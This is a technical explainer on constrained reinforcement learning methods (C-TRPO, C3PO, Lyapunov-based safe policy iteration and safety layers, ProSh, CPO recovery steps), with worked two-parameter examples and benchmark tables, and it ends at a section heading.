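In the last row, $x\log x$ lets the policy use nearly all of its slack, because this divergence is only $z$ at the limit. The idealised version of C-TRPO avoids the problem by taking the divergence in the opposite order, $D_\phi(z\|z')$, which is infinite at the limit for both functions. The practical version uses the order given above and sets the divergence to infinity whenever the predicted slack is not positive. This still excludes predicted violations, but with $x\log x$ the barrier no longer slows the policy once the slack is below about $\delta/\beta$.

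The choice of $\phi$ also determines whether the units of cost matter. The logarithmic divergence depends only on a ratio, so the units cancel. With $x\log x$, dividing all costs by 1,000 also divides the divergence by 1,000. For example, a limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode is 0.025 per step, and in per-step units the barrier at $\beta = 1$ would hardly restrict the policy. An implementer should therefore choose $\beta$ and the units together, and log the barrier's share of the combined divergence. If that share stays near zero even when the policy is close to the cost limit, the method is behaving like CPO.

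### The update and how it differs from CPO

The new policy's slack is unknown before it runs, so C-TRPO replaces $z'$ with $z - \Delta_C$, where $\Delta_C$ is the rise in cost that the surrogate predicts. Both come from the sampled episodes. For $x\log x$, the estimated divergence is

$$\hat D_\phi = \Delta_C - (z-\Delta_C)\log\frac{z}{z-\Delta_C}.$$

For a general $\phi$, the paper prints the last term of the estimate with a plus sign in one place and a minus sign in another. The correct version is $\phi(z-\Delta_C) - \phi(z) + \phi'(z)\Delta_C$, because the estimate must have zero slope at $\Delta_C = 0$.

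The rest is a TRPO step. With $g$ and $b$ for the reward and cost gradients and $H$ for the Fisher matrix, as before, C-TRPO replaces $H$ by

$$H_C = H + \beta\,\phi''(z)\,b\,b^T$$

and takes the step

$$x = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^TH_C^{-1}g}}\;H_C^{-1}g.$$

Here $\phi''(z)$ is $1/z$ for $\phi(x) = x\log x$ and $1/z^2$ for $\phi(x) = -\log x$. A line search then shortens the step until the combined divergence, measured on the batch, is at most $\delta$. If the current policy breaks the limit, the divergence is undefined, and C-TRPO takes a recovery step that only lowers the cost.

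C-TRPO replaces CPO's quadratic KL constraint and linear cost constraint with a single quadratic constraint, so it does not have to solve a dual problem and needs one conjugate gradient solve instead of two. The extra term in $H_C$ adds one inner product with $b$ to each matrix-vector product. With several limits, C-TRPO adds one such term and one cost critic per limit, and it does not have to work out which limits bind.

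The C-TRPO step has the same direction as $H^{-1}(g-\nu b)$, as the CPO step does, but the weight on cost has a different formula. With $w = \beta\phi''(z)$,

$$\nu = \frac{w\,g^TH^{-1}b}{1 + w\,b^TH^{-1}b}.$$

In CPO, $\nu$ is zero until the plain TRPO step would cross the limit, whereas in C-TRPO it is positive whenever reward and cost rise together, and it grows smoothly as the slack shrinks. The next table compares the two methods on the two-parameter example with $H = I$, $g = (1,1)$, $b = (1,0)$ and $\delta = 0.02$, using $x\log x$ and $\beta = 1$.

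| Slack | CPO $\nu$ | CPO step | CPO gain | C-TRPO $\nu$ | C-TRPO step | C-TRPO gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | (0.141, 0.141) | 0.283 | 0.09 | (0.132, 0.145) | 0.276 |
| 1 | 0 | (0.141, 0.141) | 0.283 | 0.50 | (0.082, 0.163) | 0.245 |
| 0.05 | 0.74 | (0.05, 0.194) | 0.244 | 0.95 | (0.009, 0.195) | 0.205 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | (0.01, 0.200) | 0.210 | 0.99 | (0.002, 0.199) | 0.201 |

C-TRPO gains less reward per update than CPO and approaches the constraint limit more slowly. As $\beta$ falls towards zero, its trust region grows to fill the region that CPO searches, so CPO is the limiting case.

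Smaller steps help because the cost surrogate is least reliable for large changes. Suppose the robot that stays in a hazard with probability 0.5 is rewarded for staying. Its discounted cost is 1.92 and the limit is 2.5. CPO would raise the probability to 0.656, where the predicted cost equals the limit but the true cost is 2.75. At $\delta = 0.01$, C-TRPO would raise it only to 0.528, where the predicted and true costs are both 2.03. The robot then collects new data before it moves closer to the limit.

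The barrier also shortens steps away from the limit, because the divergence is positive for any change in slack. If $g$ were $(-1,1)$ in the example, so that lowering the cost also raised the reward, the step at a slack of 0.05 would be only $(-0.009, 0.195)$. A policy near the limit therefore tends to move along it. The paper notes that C-TRPO can get stuck at the limit after starting from an infeasible policy, and these shortened steps are a likely cause.

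### What the guarantee covers

With exact idealised updates, C-TRPO would keep every policy feasible after a feasible start. The practical update relies on a surrogate and sampled costs, so it has only a worst-case bound on constraint violation, like CPO's. *Embedding Safety into RL* replaces $\delta$ in that bound with $\delta - \beta\bar D_\phi$, the part of the trust-region radius left after subtracting the barrier term.

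The improvement is small. In the table row with a slack of 1, the barrier uses a sixth of the allowance. If it used the same share at $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the permitted violation would fall from about 1,400 to about 1,280 times $\epsilon_C$.

The paper also argues that for a very large $\beta$ the bound rules out any rise in cost. This argument holds the new policy fixed while $\beta$ grows. In the two-parameter example, a very large $\beta$ gives the step (0, 0.2). The KL divergence of this step takes up the whole allowance and the barrier takes up almost none, so the error term is as large as in CPO.

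### The natural gradient version and global convergence

If the trust region shrinks towards zero, the sequence of C-TRPO updates becomes a continuous path through parameter space:

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\tau} = H_C(\theta)^{+}\,\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta),$$

where $\tau$ measures progress along the path and $^+$ denotes a pseudo-inverse, which replaces the inverse when $H_C$ has none. The paper calls the method constrained natural policy gradient (C-NPG) and proves two results about this path. A path that starts at a feasible policy never leaves the feasible set, and its reward converges to the constrained optimum. If several policies are optimal, the path ends at the one closest to the starting policy in the combined divergence, which meets as few limits exactly as an optimal policy can.

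The proof of global convergence describes a policy by its occupancy, the share of discounted time it spends on each state–action pair. Reward and cost are both linear in the occupancy, so the constrained problem becomes a linear program, where every local optimum is also global. This avoids the poor stationary points that constrained problems can have, as earlier examples showed.

The results need several conditions:

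- There are finitely many states and actions.
- Every policy visits every state with positive probability.
- The parameters can represent every policy, and small parameter changes can move the policy in every direction. A softmax over a table of scores satisfies this.
- The gradients, costs and matrices are exact, and the path is continuous.

A neural network trained on sampled episodes generally meets neither of the last two conditions. The theorem gives no convergence rate, and the paper leaves the effect of finite samples to future work. In its test problem with two states and two actions, none of the paths from ten feasible starting policies crossed the limit with $\beta$ at 0.01 or 1, and the paths stayed further from the limit with the larger value.

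### Why the barrier causes no bias

The barrier in C-TRPO measures only the change made by the current update. After each update, the measurement starts again from the new policy, where the divergence and its slope are both zero. The barrier can slow the policy down, but unlike a barrier in the objective, it never cancels the reward gradient.

Maximising $\theta$ subject to $\theta \le 1$ shows the difference. IPO with $t = 20$ stops at $\theta = 0.95$. The natural gradient path, started at $\theta = 0$ with the logarithm, $\beta = 1$ and no KL term, slows down near the limit but doesn't stop. Its slack $1 - \theta$ shrinks at a rate equal to its own square, so the slack at time $\tau$ is $1/(1+\tau)$, which is 0.5 at $\tau = 1$, 0.05 at $\tau = 19$ and 0.01 at $\tau = 99$.

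These points are also solutions of barrier problems. At time $\tau$, the path is at the policy that maximises

$$J(\pi) - \frac1\tau\,D_C(\pi\|\pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. The curve of such solutions, from the starting policy to the constrained optimum, is called the central path. IPO with a fixed $t$ settles at one point on a curve of this kind, whereas C-NPG follows the curve to its end.

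### How C-TRPO performed

*Embedding Safety into RL* compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on four running and four navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. Each run lasted 10 million steps, with five seeds per method, and C-TRPO used $\beta = 1$ throughout. The table shows its results next to CPO's. "Total excess" is the sum of the cost above the limit of 25 over all the policies that training produced.

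| Task | C-TRPO reward | CPO reward | C-TRPO final cost | CPO final cost | C-TRPO total excess | CPO total excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,099 | 3,107 | 18.8 | 25.1 | 244 | 1,324 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,834 | 2,824 | 20.0 | 23.1 | 105 | 1,142 |
| Humanoid | 5,513 | 5,570 | 12.2 | 16.2 | 186 | 117 |
| Hopper | 1,669 | 1,696 | 20.4 | 25.7 | 1,056 | 3,568 |
| RacecarCircle | 30.3 | 29.8 | 21.7 | 23.1 | 1,466 | 2,247 |
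| PointGoal | 20.9 | 20.4 | 29.6 | 28.2 | 2,460 | 2,532 |
| PointPush | 0.9 | 0.7 | 27.1 | 28.9 | 2,626 | 2,701 |
| CarButton | 1.0 | 1.1 | 36.8 | 33.5 | 6,300 | 6,067 |

C-TRPO earned about as much reward as CPO, with 3 to 11 times less excess cost on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper. On the last three navigation tasks it made almost no difference, and its final policies exceeded the limit. The accuracy of the estimated slack and cost advantages limits how well the barrier works, and these are probably harder to estimate in the navigation tasks.

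P3O had less total excess than C-TRPO on six of the eight tasks, but it often earned less reward. It earned 0.9 on RacecarCircle, compared with 30.3 for C-TRPO, and 5.7 on PointGoal, compared with 20.9.

Part of the gain over CPO could come from C-TRPO's recovery rule, which keeps an infeasible policy in recovery until its cost is below 80% of the limit. The paper tested this by giving CPO the same rule and removing it from C-TRPO. The rule helped both methods, but C-TRPO without it still had less total excess than CPO with it.

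In further tests on Ant, reward held up for $\beta$ up to 1 and fell for larger values, partly because the barrier term is noisier than the KL term. With noise added to the cost critic's predictions, the total excess grew with the noise level, and the final reward fell slightly at a level of 0.5.

### C3PO: the same idea with a PPO loss

Belouadah and colleagues group C-TRPO with the second-order trust-region methods, which they criticise because inverting the Fisher matrix takes a lot of computation. Central path proximal policy optimization (C3PO) avoids this inversion and approximately follows the central path by adding one penalty to the PPO loss.

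The derivation has three steps:

1. Separate the combined trust region into a limit on the KL divergence and a limit $\delta_B$ on the logarithmic barrier divergence, $s - 1 - \log s$.
2. For updates that raise the cost, the second limit is equivalent to a cap on the share of the slack that one update may use. The condition becomes $\Delta_C \le wz$, where $w$ depends only on $\delta_B$. A $\delta_B$ of 0.01 gives $w = 0.135$, as in the first table, and $w = 0.05$ corresponds to a $\delta_B$ of 0.0013.
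3. Replace this cap with an exact penalty.

The resulting objective is

$$L^{CLIP}(\theta) - \kappa\,\max\big(0,\ \Delta_C(\theta) - \min(z, wz)\big).$$

The minimum handles both positive and negative slack. With a slack of 4 and $w = 0.05$, the penalty starts once the predicted rise in cost exceeds 0.2. If the policy is 2 over the limit, the penalty applies until the predicted cost has fallen by 2. Setting $w = 1$ gives the P3O rule, under which the penalty starts only when the update would use up the whole slack. C3PO therefore differs from P3O in letting each update use only a small fraction of the slack without penalty. With $w = 0.05$, if the predictions were exact, 14 consecutive updates that each used the full penalty-free fraction would roughly halve the slack.

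C3PO also does not penalize steps that lower the cost, so a policy near the limit can move away from it freely, unlike in C-TRPO.

### The penalty weight and violations during training

As in P3O, the penalty weight $\kappa$ must exceed the Lagrange multiplier of the capped problem. That multiplier is larger than CPO's because the cap is tighter. In the two-parameter example at a slack of 0.05, it is 0.99 instead of 0.74. The theory allows a different weight $\kappa_k$ at each update, and the reported experiments use a value of 30. An implementer who raises the weight gradually should expect violations while it is still below that multiplier.

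Even with a large enough weight, C3PO may produce infeasible policies during training because the penalty for a violation is finite, whereas C-TRPO rejects any step with a predicted violation. As with P3O, clipping does not bound the update, and the exactness proof does not cover neural networks. However, C3PO can start from an infeasible policy without a separate recovery step.

| Setting | Published value | Sign that it is too low | Sign that it is too high |
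|---|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO weight $\beta$ | 1, with $x\log x$ | The cost overshoots the limit repeatedly, as with CPO | Reward falls while the cost stays far below the limit |
| C3PO allowance $w$ | 0.05 | The cost approaches the limit very slowly and reward lags | Updates reach the limit in a few steps and overshoot, as with P3O |

### How C3PO performed

The C3PO experiments used the same eight tasks, limit of 25, and number of steps and seeds. They included new results for C-TRPO, which differ slightly from those above. Each entry gives the final reward, with the final cost in brackets.

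| Task | C3PO | C-TRPO | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,043 (15.0) | 3,019 (13.2) | 3,122 (21.2) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,458 (13.3) | 2,841 (12.1) | 3,020 (27.0) |
| Humanoid | 5,389 (1.2) | 5,746 (12.2) | 5,492 (4.2) |
| Hopper | 1,674 (9.9) | 1,621 (17.7) | 1,633 (14.6) |
| RacecarCircle | 25.9 (5.0) | 29.5 (20.2) | 0.9 (13.1) |
| PointGoal | 23.8 (37.9) | 19.3 (23.3) | 5.7 (17.1) |
| PointPush | 4.5 (20.2) | 1.0 (25.3) | 0.7 (14.1) |
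| CarButton | 2.3 (53.4) | 1.1 (34.0) | 0.2 (40.9) |

The table only partly supports the paper's conclusion that C3PO earns more reward than earlier PPO-style penalty methods and keeps to the limit more strictly. C3PO earned far more than P3O on RacecarCircle and PointPush while staying within the limit, but it earned less than P3O on three of the four running tasks. Its high rewards on PointGoal and CarButton came with costs well over the limit.

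On the other six tasks, C3PO left between 4.8 and 23.8 of the allowed cost unused. The large penalty weight acting on noisy cost estimates, which also pushed the policy below the limit in the earlier P3O example, is a more likely cause than the small allowance per update. The small allowance would not explain the unused cost over a long run, since the slack halves every 14 updates.

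## Turning one safe policy into a limit for every state (Lyapunov methods)

In control theory, a Lyapunov function gives each state of a system a number that never rises as the system moves. An engineer can use it to prove how the system will behave in the long run by checking only how the number changes at each moment. The standard example is energy. A ball rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction at every moment, so an engineer can prove that it will come to rest at the bottom without calculating its path.

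Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) applied Lyapunov functions to cost limits in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The limit is on the total cost of an episode, but a policy chooses its actions state by state. Chow and colleagues start from a baseline policy $\pi_B$ that they know to be feasible and use it to build a function that bounds the future cost from every state. Any new policy that satisfies a simple condition in each state then meets the overall limit.

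### The condition and its proof

In this setting, an episode starts in state $s_0$ and ends after a finite number of steps, the cost $C(s)$ depends only on the state, and there is no discounting. The condition on a policy $\pi$ in state $s$ is

$$C(s) + \sum_a \pi(a|s)\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,L(s') \le L(s).$$

A function $L$ is a Lyapunov function for the baseline if it has three properties:

- It is never negative, and it is zero once the episode has ended.
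- Its value at the start, $L(s_0)$, is at most the cost limit $d$.
- The baseline policy meets the condition in every state.

The proof that every other policy meeting the condition is also feasible takes three steps:

1. Rearrange the condition. The cost of each step is at most the expected fall in $L$ during that step.
2. Add this up over an episode of $T$ steps. All the intermediate values of $L$ cancel, which leaves
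$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} C(s_t)\Big] \le L(s_0) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[L(s_T)].$$
3. The last term is zero because the episode has ended, and $L(s_0)\le d$. The expected cost is therefore at most $d$.

The proof holds no matter how far the new policy is from the baseline. Unlike the CPO surrogate, $L$ assigns a value to every state that the new policy might reach.

### Spreading the unused budget

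The simplest choice for $L$ is the baseline's own expected future cost. It satisfies all three properties, but it only admits policies that cost no more than the baseline in any state. If the limit is 25 and the baseline costs 15, the remaining 10 goes unused. Chow and colleagues therefore add an allowance $e(s)\ge0$ to the cost of each state and let $L$ be the baseline's expected total of cost plus allowance. The condition becomes

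$$\sum_a\big(\pi(a|s)-\pi_B(a|s)\big)\,Q_L(s,a)\le e(s),$$

where $Q_L(s,a)$ is the expected total of cost plus allowance after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the baseline. In each state, the change in action probabilities may raise this total by at most the allowance.

A linear program chooses the allowances. With $N_B(s)$ for the baseline's expected number of visits to state $s$ per episode, it is

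$$\max_{e\ge0}\ \sum_s e(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_s N_B(s)\,e(s)\le d-J_C(\pi_B).$$

Larger allowances admit more policies, so the best one is more likely to be among them. But the solution gives the whole budget to the state that the baseline visits least. If the budget is 10 and the baseline visits that state 0.05 times per episode on average, its allowance is 10/0.05 = 200, and every other state's allowance is zero. If the baseline never visits some state, the formula divides by zero.

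The alternative is to give every state the same allowance, equal to the slack divided by the baseline's expected episode length. For an expected length of 100 steps, the allowance is (25 − 15)/100 = 0.1 per step. The value of $L$ at the start is then 15 + 100 × 0.1 = 25, which equals the limit.

The robot from the earlier example cuts across a hazard one time in three, and cutting across has an expected cost 3 higher than driving round. With an allowance of 0.1 per step, the probability of cutting across may rise by 0.1/3, from 33.3% to 36.7%. If cutting across also shortens the episode by five steps, it uses five fewer allowances, so the difference falls to 2.5 and the probability may rise to 37.3%.

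With discounting, the constant allowance is $(1-\gamma)(d-J_C(\pi_B))$. The next table shows both forms applied to the earlier robot, which moves between open floor and a hazard and earns reward for staying in the hazard. Its discounted cost is 1.92 and the limit is 2.5. Each method raises the probability of staying in the hazard from 0.5 as far as its rule allows.

| Rule | New probability of staying | True cost |
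|---|---|---|
| Same allowance in both states | 0.503 | 1.93 |
| Whole allowance on the hazard | 0.620 | 2.50 |
| CPO's cost surrogate | 0.656 | 2.75 |

The linear program selects the second row because the robot spends the least time in the hazard, and the resulting policy meets the limit exactly. The constant form is safe but slow because most of its allowance goes to the open floor, where the policy has nothing to change. It takes more than 30 updates to use half of the slack.

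### Safe policy iteration and safe value iteration

Both algorithms need a known model of the environment and a finite number of states. Safe policy iteration repeats four steps:

1. Calculate the expected future cost of the current policy, which serves as the baseline.
2. Compute the allowances and the function $L$.
3. Calculate the current policy's expected future reward.
4. In every state, choose the action probabilities with the highest expected reward that meet the condition. This is a small linear program with one unknown per action.

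Chow and colleagues prove that every policy in the sequence is feasible if the first one is. The current policy always meets its own condition, so step 4 has at least one solution, and the proof above applies to any solution. They also prove that the expected reward never falls in any state, because keeping the current policy is always an option. The sequence converges if both optimisation steps include a small extra term that makes their solutions unique.

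Safe value iteration updates a running estimate of the action values one step at a time instead of fully evaluating each policy's reward, and it rebuilds $L$ from the latest policy. The paper proves feasibility and convergence for it, but not steady improvement.

Neither algorithm is guaranteed to reach the best feasible policy. Suppose an episode has two shortcuts, A and B, each with a cost of 1, and the limit is 1. Shortcut A earns 1 and shortcut B earns 3, so the best policy always takes B and never A. A baseline that takes neither has a slack of 1. With two steps per episode, the constant allowance is 0.5 per step, so the new policy takes each shortcut half the time. It earns 2 and has no slack left. Taking B more often would break the condition at B, and taking A less often would lower the reward, so the algorithm stops. CPO would continue, because it constrains the average over all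 states and can therefore offset more cost at B with less cost at A.

Chow and colleagues do prove optimality for a baseline that is close enough to the best policy $\pi^*$. With $T_{max}$ for the longest possible episode, a cost of at most 1 per step and $\bar D$ for the largest expected cost that any policy can incur from any state, the requirement is

$$2\,T_{max}\,\max_s D_{TV}(\pi^*\|\pi_B)[s]\ \le\ \min\left\{\frac{d-J_C(\pi_B)}{T_{max}},\ \frac{T_{max}-\bar D}{T_{max}+\bar D}\right\}.$$

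For a slack of 10 and episodes of at most 100 steps, the first term is 0.1, so the two policies can differ by at most 0.0005 in total variation distance in any state. If some policy can incur a cost at every step of the longest episode, the second term is zero and the baseline must already be optimal. The theorem also uses a specific allowance that depends on the unknown $\pi^*$. Chow and colleagues admit that the requirement is hard to verify.

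### Versions with neural networks

For large problems, Chow and colleagues replace the exact calculations with three networks, which estimate future reward, future cost and the number of steps left. The last two estimates give the constant allowance and $Q_L$. The algorithm solves the small linear program for each state in a batch. The policy network then learns to reproduce the resulting probabilities, which is called distillation. Safe DQN estimates the reward of the best permitted actions, while safe DPI estimates the reward of the current policy. Both reuse data from earlier policies, whereas CPO discards each batch after one update.

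Instead of solving the linear program, the algorithm can add an entropy bonus with weight $\tau$, which takes less computation. The action probabilities are then proportional to $\exp\big((Q(s,a)-\lambda(s)\,Q_L(s,a))/\tau\big)$, where $Q$ is the estimated reward. The algorithm finds the multiplier $\lambda(s)$ separately for each state by binary search, so the multiplier doesn't lag behind the cost as a learned one does.

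### Tests in a grid world

In the 2018 experiments, an agent had to reach a goal quickly on a 25 × 25 grid, where 5% of moves went in a random direction. Each obstacle it passed through added 1 to the constraint cost, which was usually limited to 5. When the model was known, the comparison included a Lagrangian method, two simpler conservative methods and an exact linear program over all state–action pairs. Results were averaged over 20 trials.

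Safe policy iteration stayed within the limit and earned a good return at every obstacle density from 0 to 0.5. Safe value iteration also always stayed within the limit, but its return fell in crowded grids because of numerical instability. The conservative methods hardly improved on the baseline. One of them caps the expected cost of every next step at the limit divided by the longest episode length, which rules out even a single risky move. The Lagrangian method came close to the best return in most settings but broke the limit in the most crowded grids.

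On a 60 × 60 grid, each update took about 25 seconds. Safe policy iteration needed 60 updates, or roughly 1,500 seconds, and safe value iteration needed about 200, or roughly 5,000 seconds. The exact linear program took over 9,500 seconds, but it found the optimal policy.

When the agent had to learn without a model, safe DQN and safe DPI reached returns similar to their unconstrained counterparts in some cases. Once they found a safe policy, all later policies stayed safe. The Lagrangian method often had lower returns and broke the limit more readily. Chow and colleagues started these runs from a randomised policy to make the task harder, but the safety guarantee assumes a safe starting policy. The runs therefore don't test the guarantee before the first safe policy appears, and the methods offer no protection until then.

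### Continuous actions: projecting the parameters

A robot with continuous controls has infinitely many states and actions, so no algorithm can solve a linear program for each state. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) gives two ways around this. Both work with PPO and with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains a deterministic policy on stored data.

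The first method, parameter projection, linearizes the conditions in the policy's parameters and replaces them with their average over the sampled states. Chow and colleagues point out that, with the constant allowance, this average is CPO's cost constraint. Their PPO version replaces the trust region with a KL-divergence penalty weighted by $\beta$. The resulting update is CPO's closed-form step with $\beta$ in place of the calculated multiplier $\lambda^*$, and without a line search. Unlike PCPO's projection, it accounts for reward and cost in one step.

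Averaging lets a policy exceed its allowance in one state if it stays under it in others, so the Lyapunov proof, which needs the limit to hold in every state, no longer applies. The method is also subject to the errors of CPO's surrogate, but it can make the trade between shortcuts A and B that safe policy iteration can't.

### Continuous actions: a safety layer

The second method keeps a condition for each state and corrects individual actions. It adapts the safety layer, which Dalal and colleagues had proposed in 2018 for limits on single steps. The policy network first proposes an action $a_p$. A final layer then replaces it with the nearest action that satisfies a linear version of the condition,

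$$(a-a_B)^T g_C\le e,$$

where $a_B$ is the baseline's action in that state and $g_C$ is the gradient of the cost critic with respect to the action. For one limit, the solution is

$$a=a_p-\max\left(0,\ \frac{g_C^T(a_p-a_B)-e}{g_C^Tg_C}\right)g_C.$$

Suppose the action is a single number, such as speed, with $a_B=0.2$, $a_p=0.5$, $g_C=2$ and $e=0.1$. The proposed action would raise the expected cost by 0.6 relative to $a_B$. The layer lowers the action to 0.25, which limits the increase to 0.1. The paper prints a plus sign in front of the correction, which would raise the action to 0.75 and the increase to 1.1, so implementers should use the formula above.

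The correction is a function of the network's output, so training can pass gradients through it, and any standard policy-gradient method can optimise the policy. The layer also acts at every step, whereas parameter projection acts only when the policy is updated.

### Tests on simulated and real robots

The simulated tasks had the following limits.

| Task | Source of cost | Steps per episode | Limit with DDPG | Limit with PPO |
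|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Speed above 1 | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| Point-Circle | Leaving the safe zone | 65 | 7 | 7 |
| Point-Gather | Bombs | 15 | 4 | 2 |
| Ant-Gather | Bombs | 500 | 10 | 5 |

Over ten seeds, the Lyapunov methods quickly brought the cost under the limit, while the Lagrangian method tended to oscillate around it. The safety layer often learned faster and broke the limit less than parameter projection did. DDPG usually learned faster than PPO, but PPO held the limit better. The Lagrangian method clearly won only on Point-Circle with DDPG, where it earned much more reward but broke the limit more often.

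These tests are weaker than they look. The Point-Gather limits are 20 to 40 times looser than the CPO paper's limit of 0.1 bombs, and the reward already includes a penalty of 10 per bomb. Chow and colleagues searched over many settings and reported the best result for each algorithm. They also used their own PPO version of parameter projection to represent CPO, so the experiments don't include CPO with its line search.

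In the harder navigation test, a wheeled robot used a laser scanner to reach goals 5 to 10 metres away. The cost measured its speed during collisions, with a limit of 100. The Lyapunov methods reached the goal within the limit more often than the other methods, but every method ended training with a cost above it. Chow and colleagues attribute this to errors in the networks, randomness in the task and a limit that was too strict. In a larger building, with goals up to 15 metres away, success rates fell for all methods as the distance grew, but the Lyapunov methods still had the highest rates.

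They then ran the safety-layer policy on a real Fetch robot in an office, where it travelled 500 metres through narrow corridors and past people. It avoided obstacles and sometimes stopped when it found no clear path, but it wobbled, which it had not done in simulation. No other method was run on the robot, and the paper gives no collision costs for the run, so the trial shows that the policy transfers but not how well it keeps the limit.

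### What the guarantee needs

The proof is exact, but an algorithm that learns from data meets its conditions only approximately. Three requirements matter most.

**The method needs an accurate cost critic.** In the example with a limit of 25, the allowance is 0.1 per step, while the critic's predictions are around 15. Suppose the critic underestimates the effect of the policy change by 0.1 in every state, an error of less than 1% of the predicted cost. A policy that passes every check can then add 0.2 per step, which over 100 steps raises the total cost from 15 to 35, 10 above the limit.

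The baseline must be feasible. If its cost is 30, the slack is −5 and the allowance is −0.05 per step. The current policy then fails its own condition, and there may be no policy that meets it. Chow and colleagues suggest starting from the policy with the lowest cost, but a robot without a model has to learn that policy first and may break the limit while learning it.

The exact condition holds for policy changes of any size, but small changes limit the effect of errors. If the critic's error is at most 1 for any action and the update shifts 5% of the probability, the error in the condition is at most 2 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.1. The safety layer also relies on a linear approximation, which can be poor for large changes. Suppose a change $u$ in the action raises the cost by $0.1u+2u^2$. The layer uses only the slope at the baseline's action, which is 0.1, so an allowance of 0.1 permits $u=1$, even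 though this raises the cost by 2.1.

The policy network also introduces error, because distillation only approximates the permitted probabilities, and only in sampled states. An implementer can log the share of fresh states in which the new policy breaks its condition, and compare the measured cost of the next batch with the estimate of $L(s_0)$. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) identifies this gap as the open problem for Lyapunov methods in general. It is unclear whether the condition still holds when a network approximates the Lyapunov function and the agent moves to states unlike its training data.

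### A risk budget instead of a baseline

Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, criticise Lyapunov methods for depending on accurate cost critics, local linear approximations and a well-behaved baseline. They also wrongly describe the baseline as fixed, when Chow and colleagues replace it with the latest policy as training proceeds. The other objections match the weaknesses above.

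Their algorithm, ProSh, adds a risk budget to the state, which is the expected discounted cost that the agent may still incur. The policy proposes actions and a share of the budget for each. A backup critic estimates the lowest future cost achievable after each action, and a function called a shield then adjusts the proposal:

1. It raises each action's share to at least the backup critic's estimate.
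2. If the average share exceeds the budget, it mixes in the safest action with just enough probability to bring the average back down.
3. After the move, it updates the budget to reflect the cost incurred and the new state.

Suppose the budget is 1, the proposed action needs 3 and the safest action needs 0.5. Leaving discounting aside, the shield picks the safest action 80% of the time and the proposed action 20% of the time, because 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1. Forbidding every action that needs more than the budget would be too strict, because the limit applies to expected cost.

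If the backup critic's largest error in any state and action is $\Delta_b$, the expected discounted cost exceeds the starting budget by at most $2\Delta_b/(1-\gamma)$. This bound holds without a feasible baseline or small updates. The backup critic also has a fixed target, the lowest achievable cost, whereas a Lyapunov method has to re-estimate the cost of each new policy. But at $\gamma=0.99$, an error of only 0.1 allows an excess of 20, and nobody can measure the largest error over all states of a robot task. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest starting with a budget below the limit to leave a margin. Their proof that shielded policies can reach the best feasible reward covers only deterministic environments, in which an action taken in a given state always has the same result.

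The ProSh experiments covered six Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with three seeds and cost limits of 5 or 10. ProSh stayed under the limit throughout training on HalfCheetah and Hopper, and after a short initial phase on the two Circle tasks. On the two Goal tasks, its average cost was below the limit with occasional small violations, and it earned less reward than CPO, which exceeded the limit. Like ProSh, PPO-Saute adds the remaining budget to the state, but it enforces the budget in every episode. It was the only other method that was usually safe, and it earned more reward than ProSh on Hopper but almost none on the Goal tasks. The paper criticises Lyapunov methods but doesn't compare ProSh with any of them, so it's unclear whether ProSh keeps to the limit better than they do.

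## Getting back under the limit after a violation

A policy can be over its cost limit because training started there or because an update raised the cost more than the surrogate predicted. The CPO and C-TRPO guarantees assume the current policy is feasible, so both algorithms need a separate rule for when it isn't. Other methods stop working in that case.

The two-parameter example shows how much the rules differ. $H$ is still the identity, with $g = (1,1)$, $b = (1,0)$ and $\delta = 0.02$, but the policy now exceeds its limit by $c = 0.3$. The longest step in the trust region has length $\sqrt{2\delta} = 0.2$ and lowers the predicted cost by at most 0.2, so no policy in the trust region meets the limit. The table gives each method's next update, assuming that the P3O and Lagrangian updates stop at the same KL divergence.

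| Method | Step | Excess left | Predicted reward change | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, C-TRPO and CRPO | (−0.2, 0) | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.020 |
| P3O with $\kappa = 20$ | (−0.200, 0.011) | 0.10 | −0.19 | 0.020 |
| PCPO | (−0.3, 0.141) | 0 | −0.16 | 0.055 |
| Lagrangian, multiplier at 2 | (−0.141, 0.141) | 0.16 | 0 | 0.020 |
| Lagrangian, multiplier at 0 | (0.141, 0.141) | 0.44 | +0.28 | 0.020 |

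### The cost-only step in CPO

When no policy in the trust region meets the limit, CPO ignores the reward and takes the step

$$x = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^TH^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b.$$

The recovery step is a TRPO step that uses the negative cost as its objective. It uses the whole KL allowance and, to first order, lowers the cost as far as the trust region permits. A line search follows, as in a normal update.

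Achiam and colleagues chose this direction because the ordinary CPO step approaches it as the excess grows. At an excess of 0.15 the ordinary step is (−0.15, 0.132), at 0.19 it is (−0.19, 0.062), and at 0.20 it is (−0.2, 0). The algorithm therefore enters recovery without a sudden change of direction. It also returns to ordinary steps automatically. After the step in the table, the excess is 0.1, which the next ordinary CPO step can remove while raising the reward.

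Yang and colleagues object that progress can be slow. If the excess were 3 instead of 0.3, CPO would need 15 updates in the example, each with a fresh batch of data from a policy that violates the limit. The formula also handles only one cost. With several limits, a step that lowers one cost may raise another. The CPO experiments had a single limit, so they did not test this case.

A safety margin makes recovery necessary less often. Achiam and colleagues train a model to estimate the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, and add that probability to each step's cost. The agent then incurs some cost before it reaches the hazard, which also gives the critic a smoother signal to learn from. In their tests, this generally improved compliance with the true limit and nearly cancelled CPO's approximation errors, although CPO came close to the limit without it.

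### Projecting from any distance

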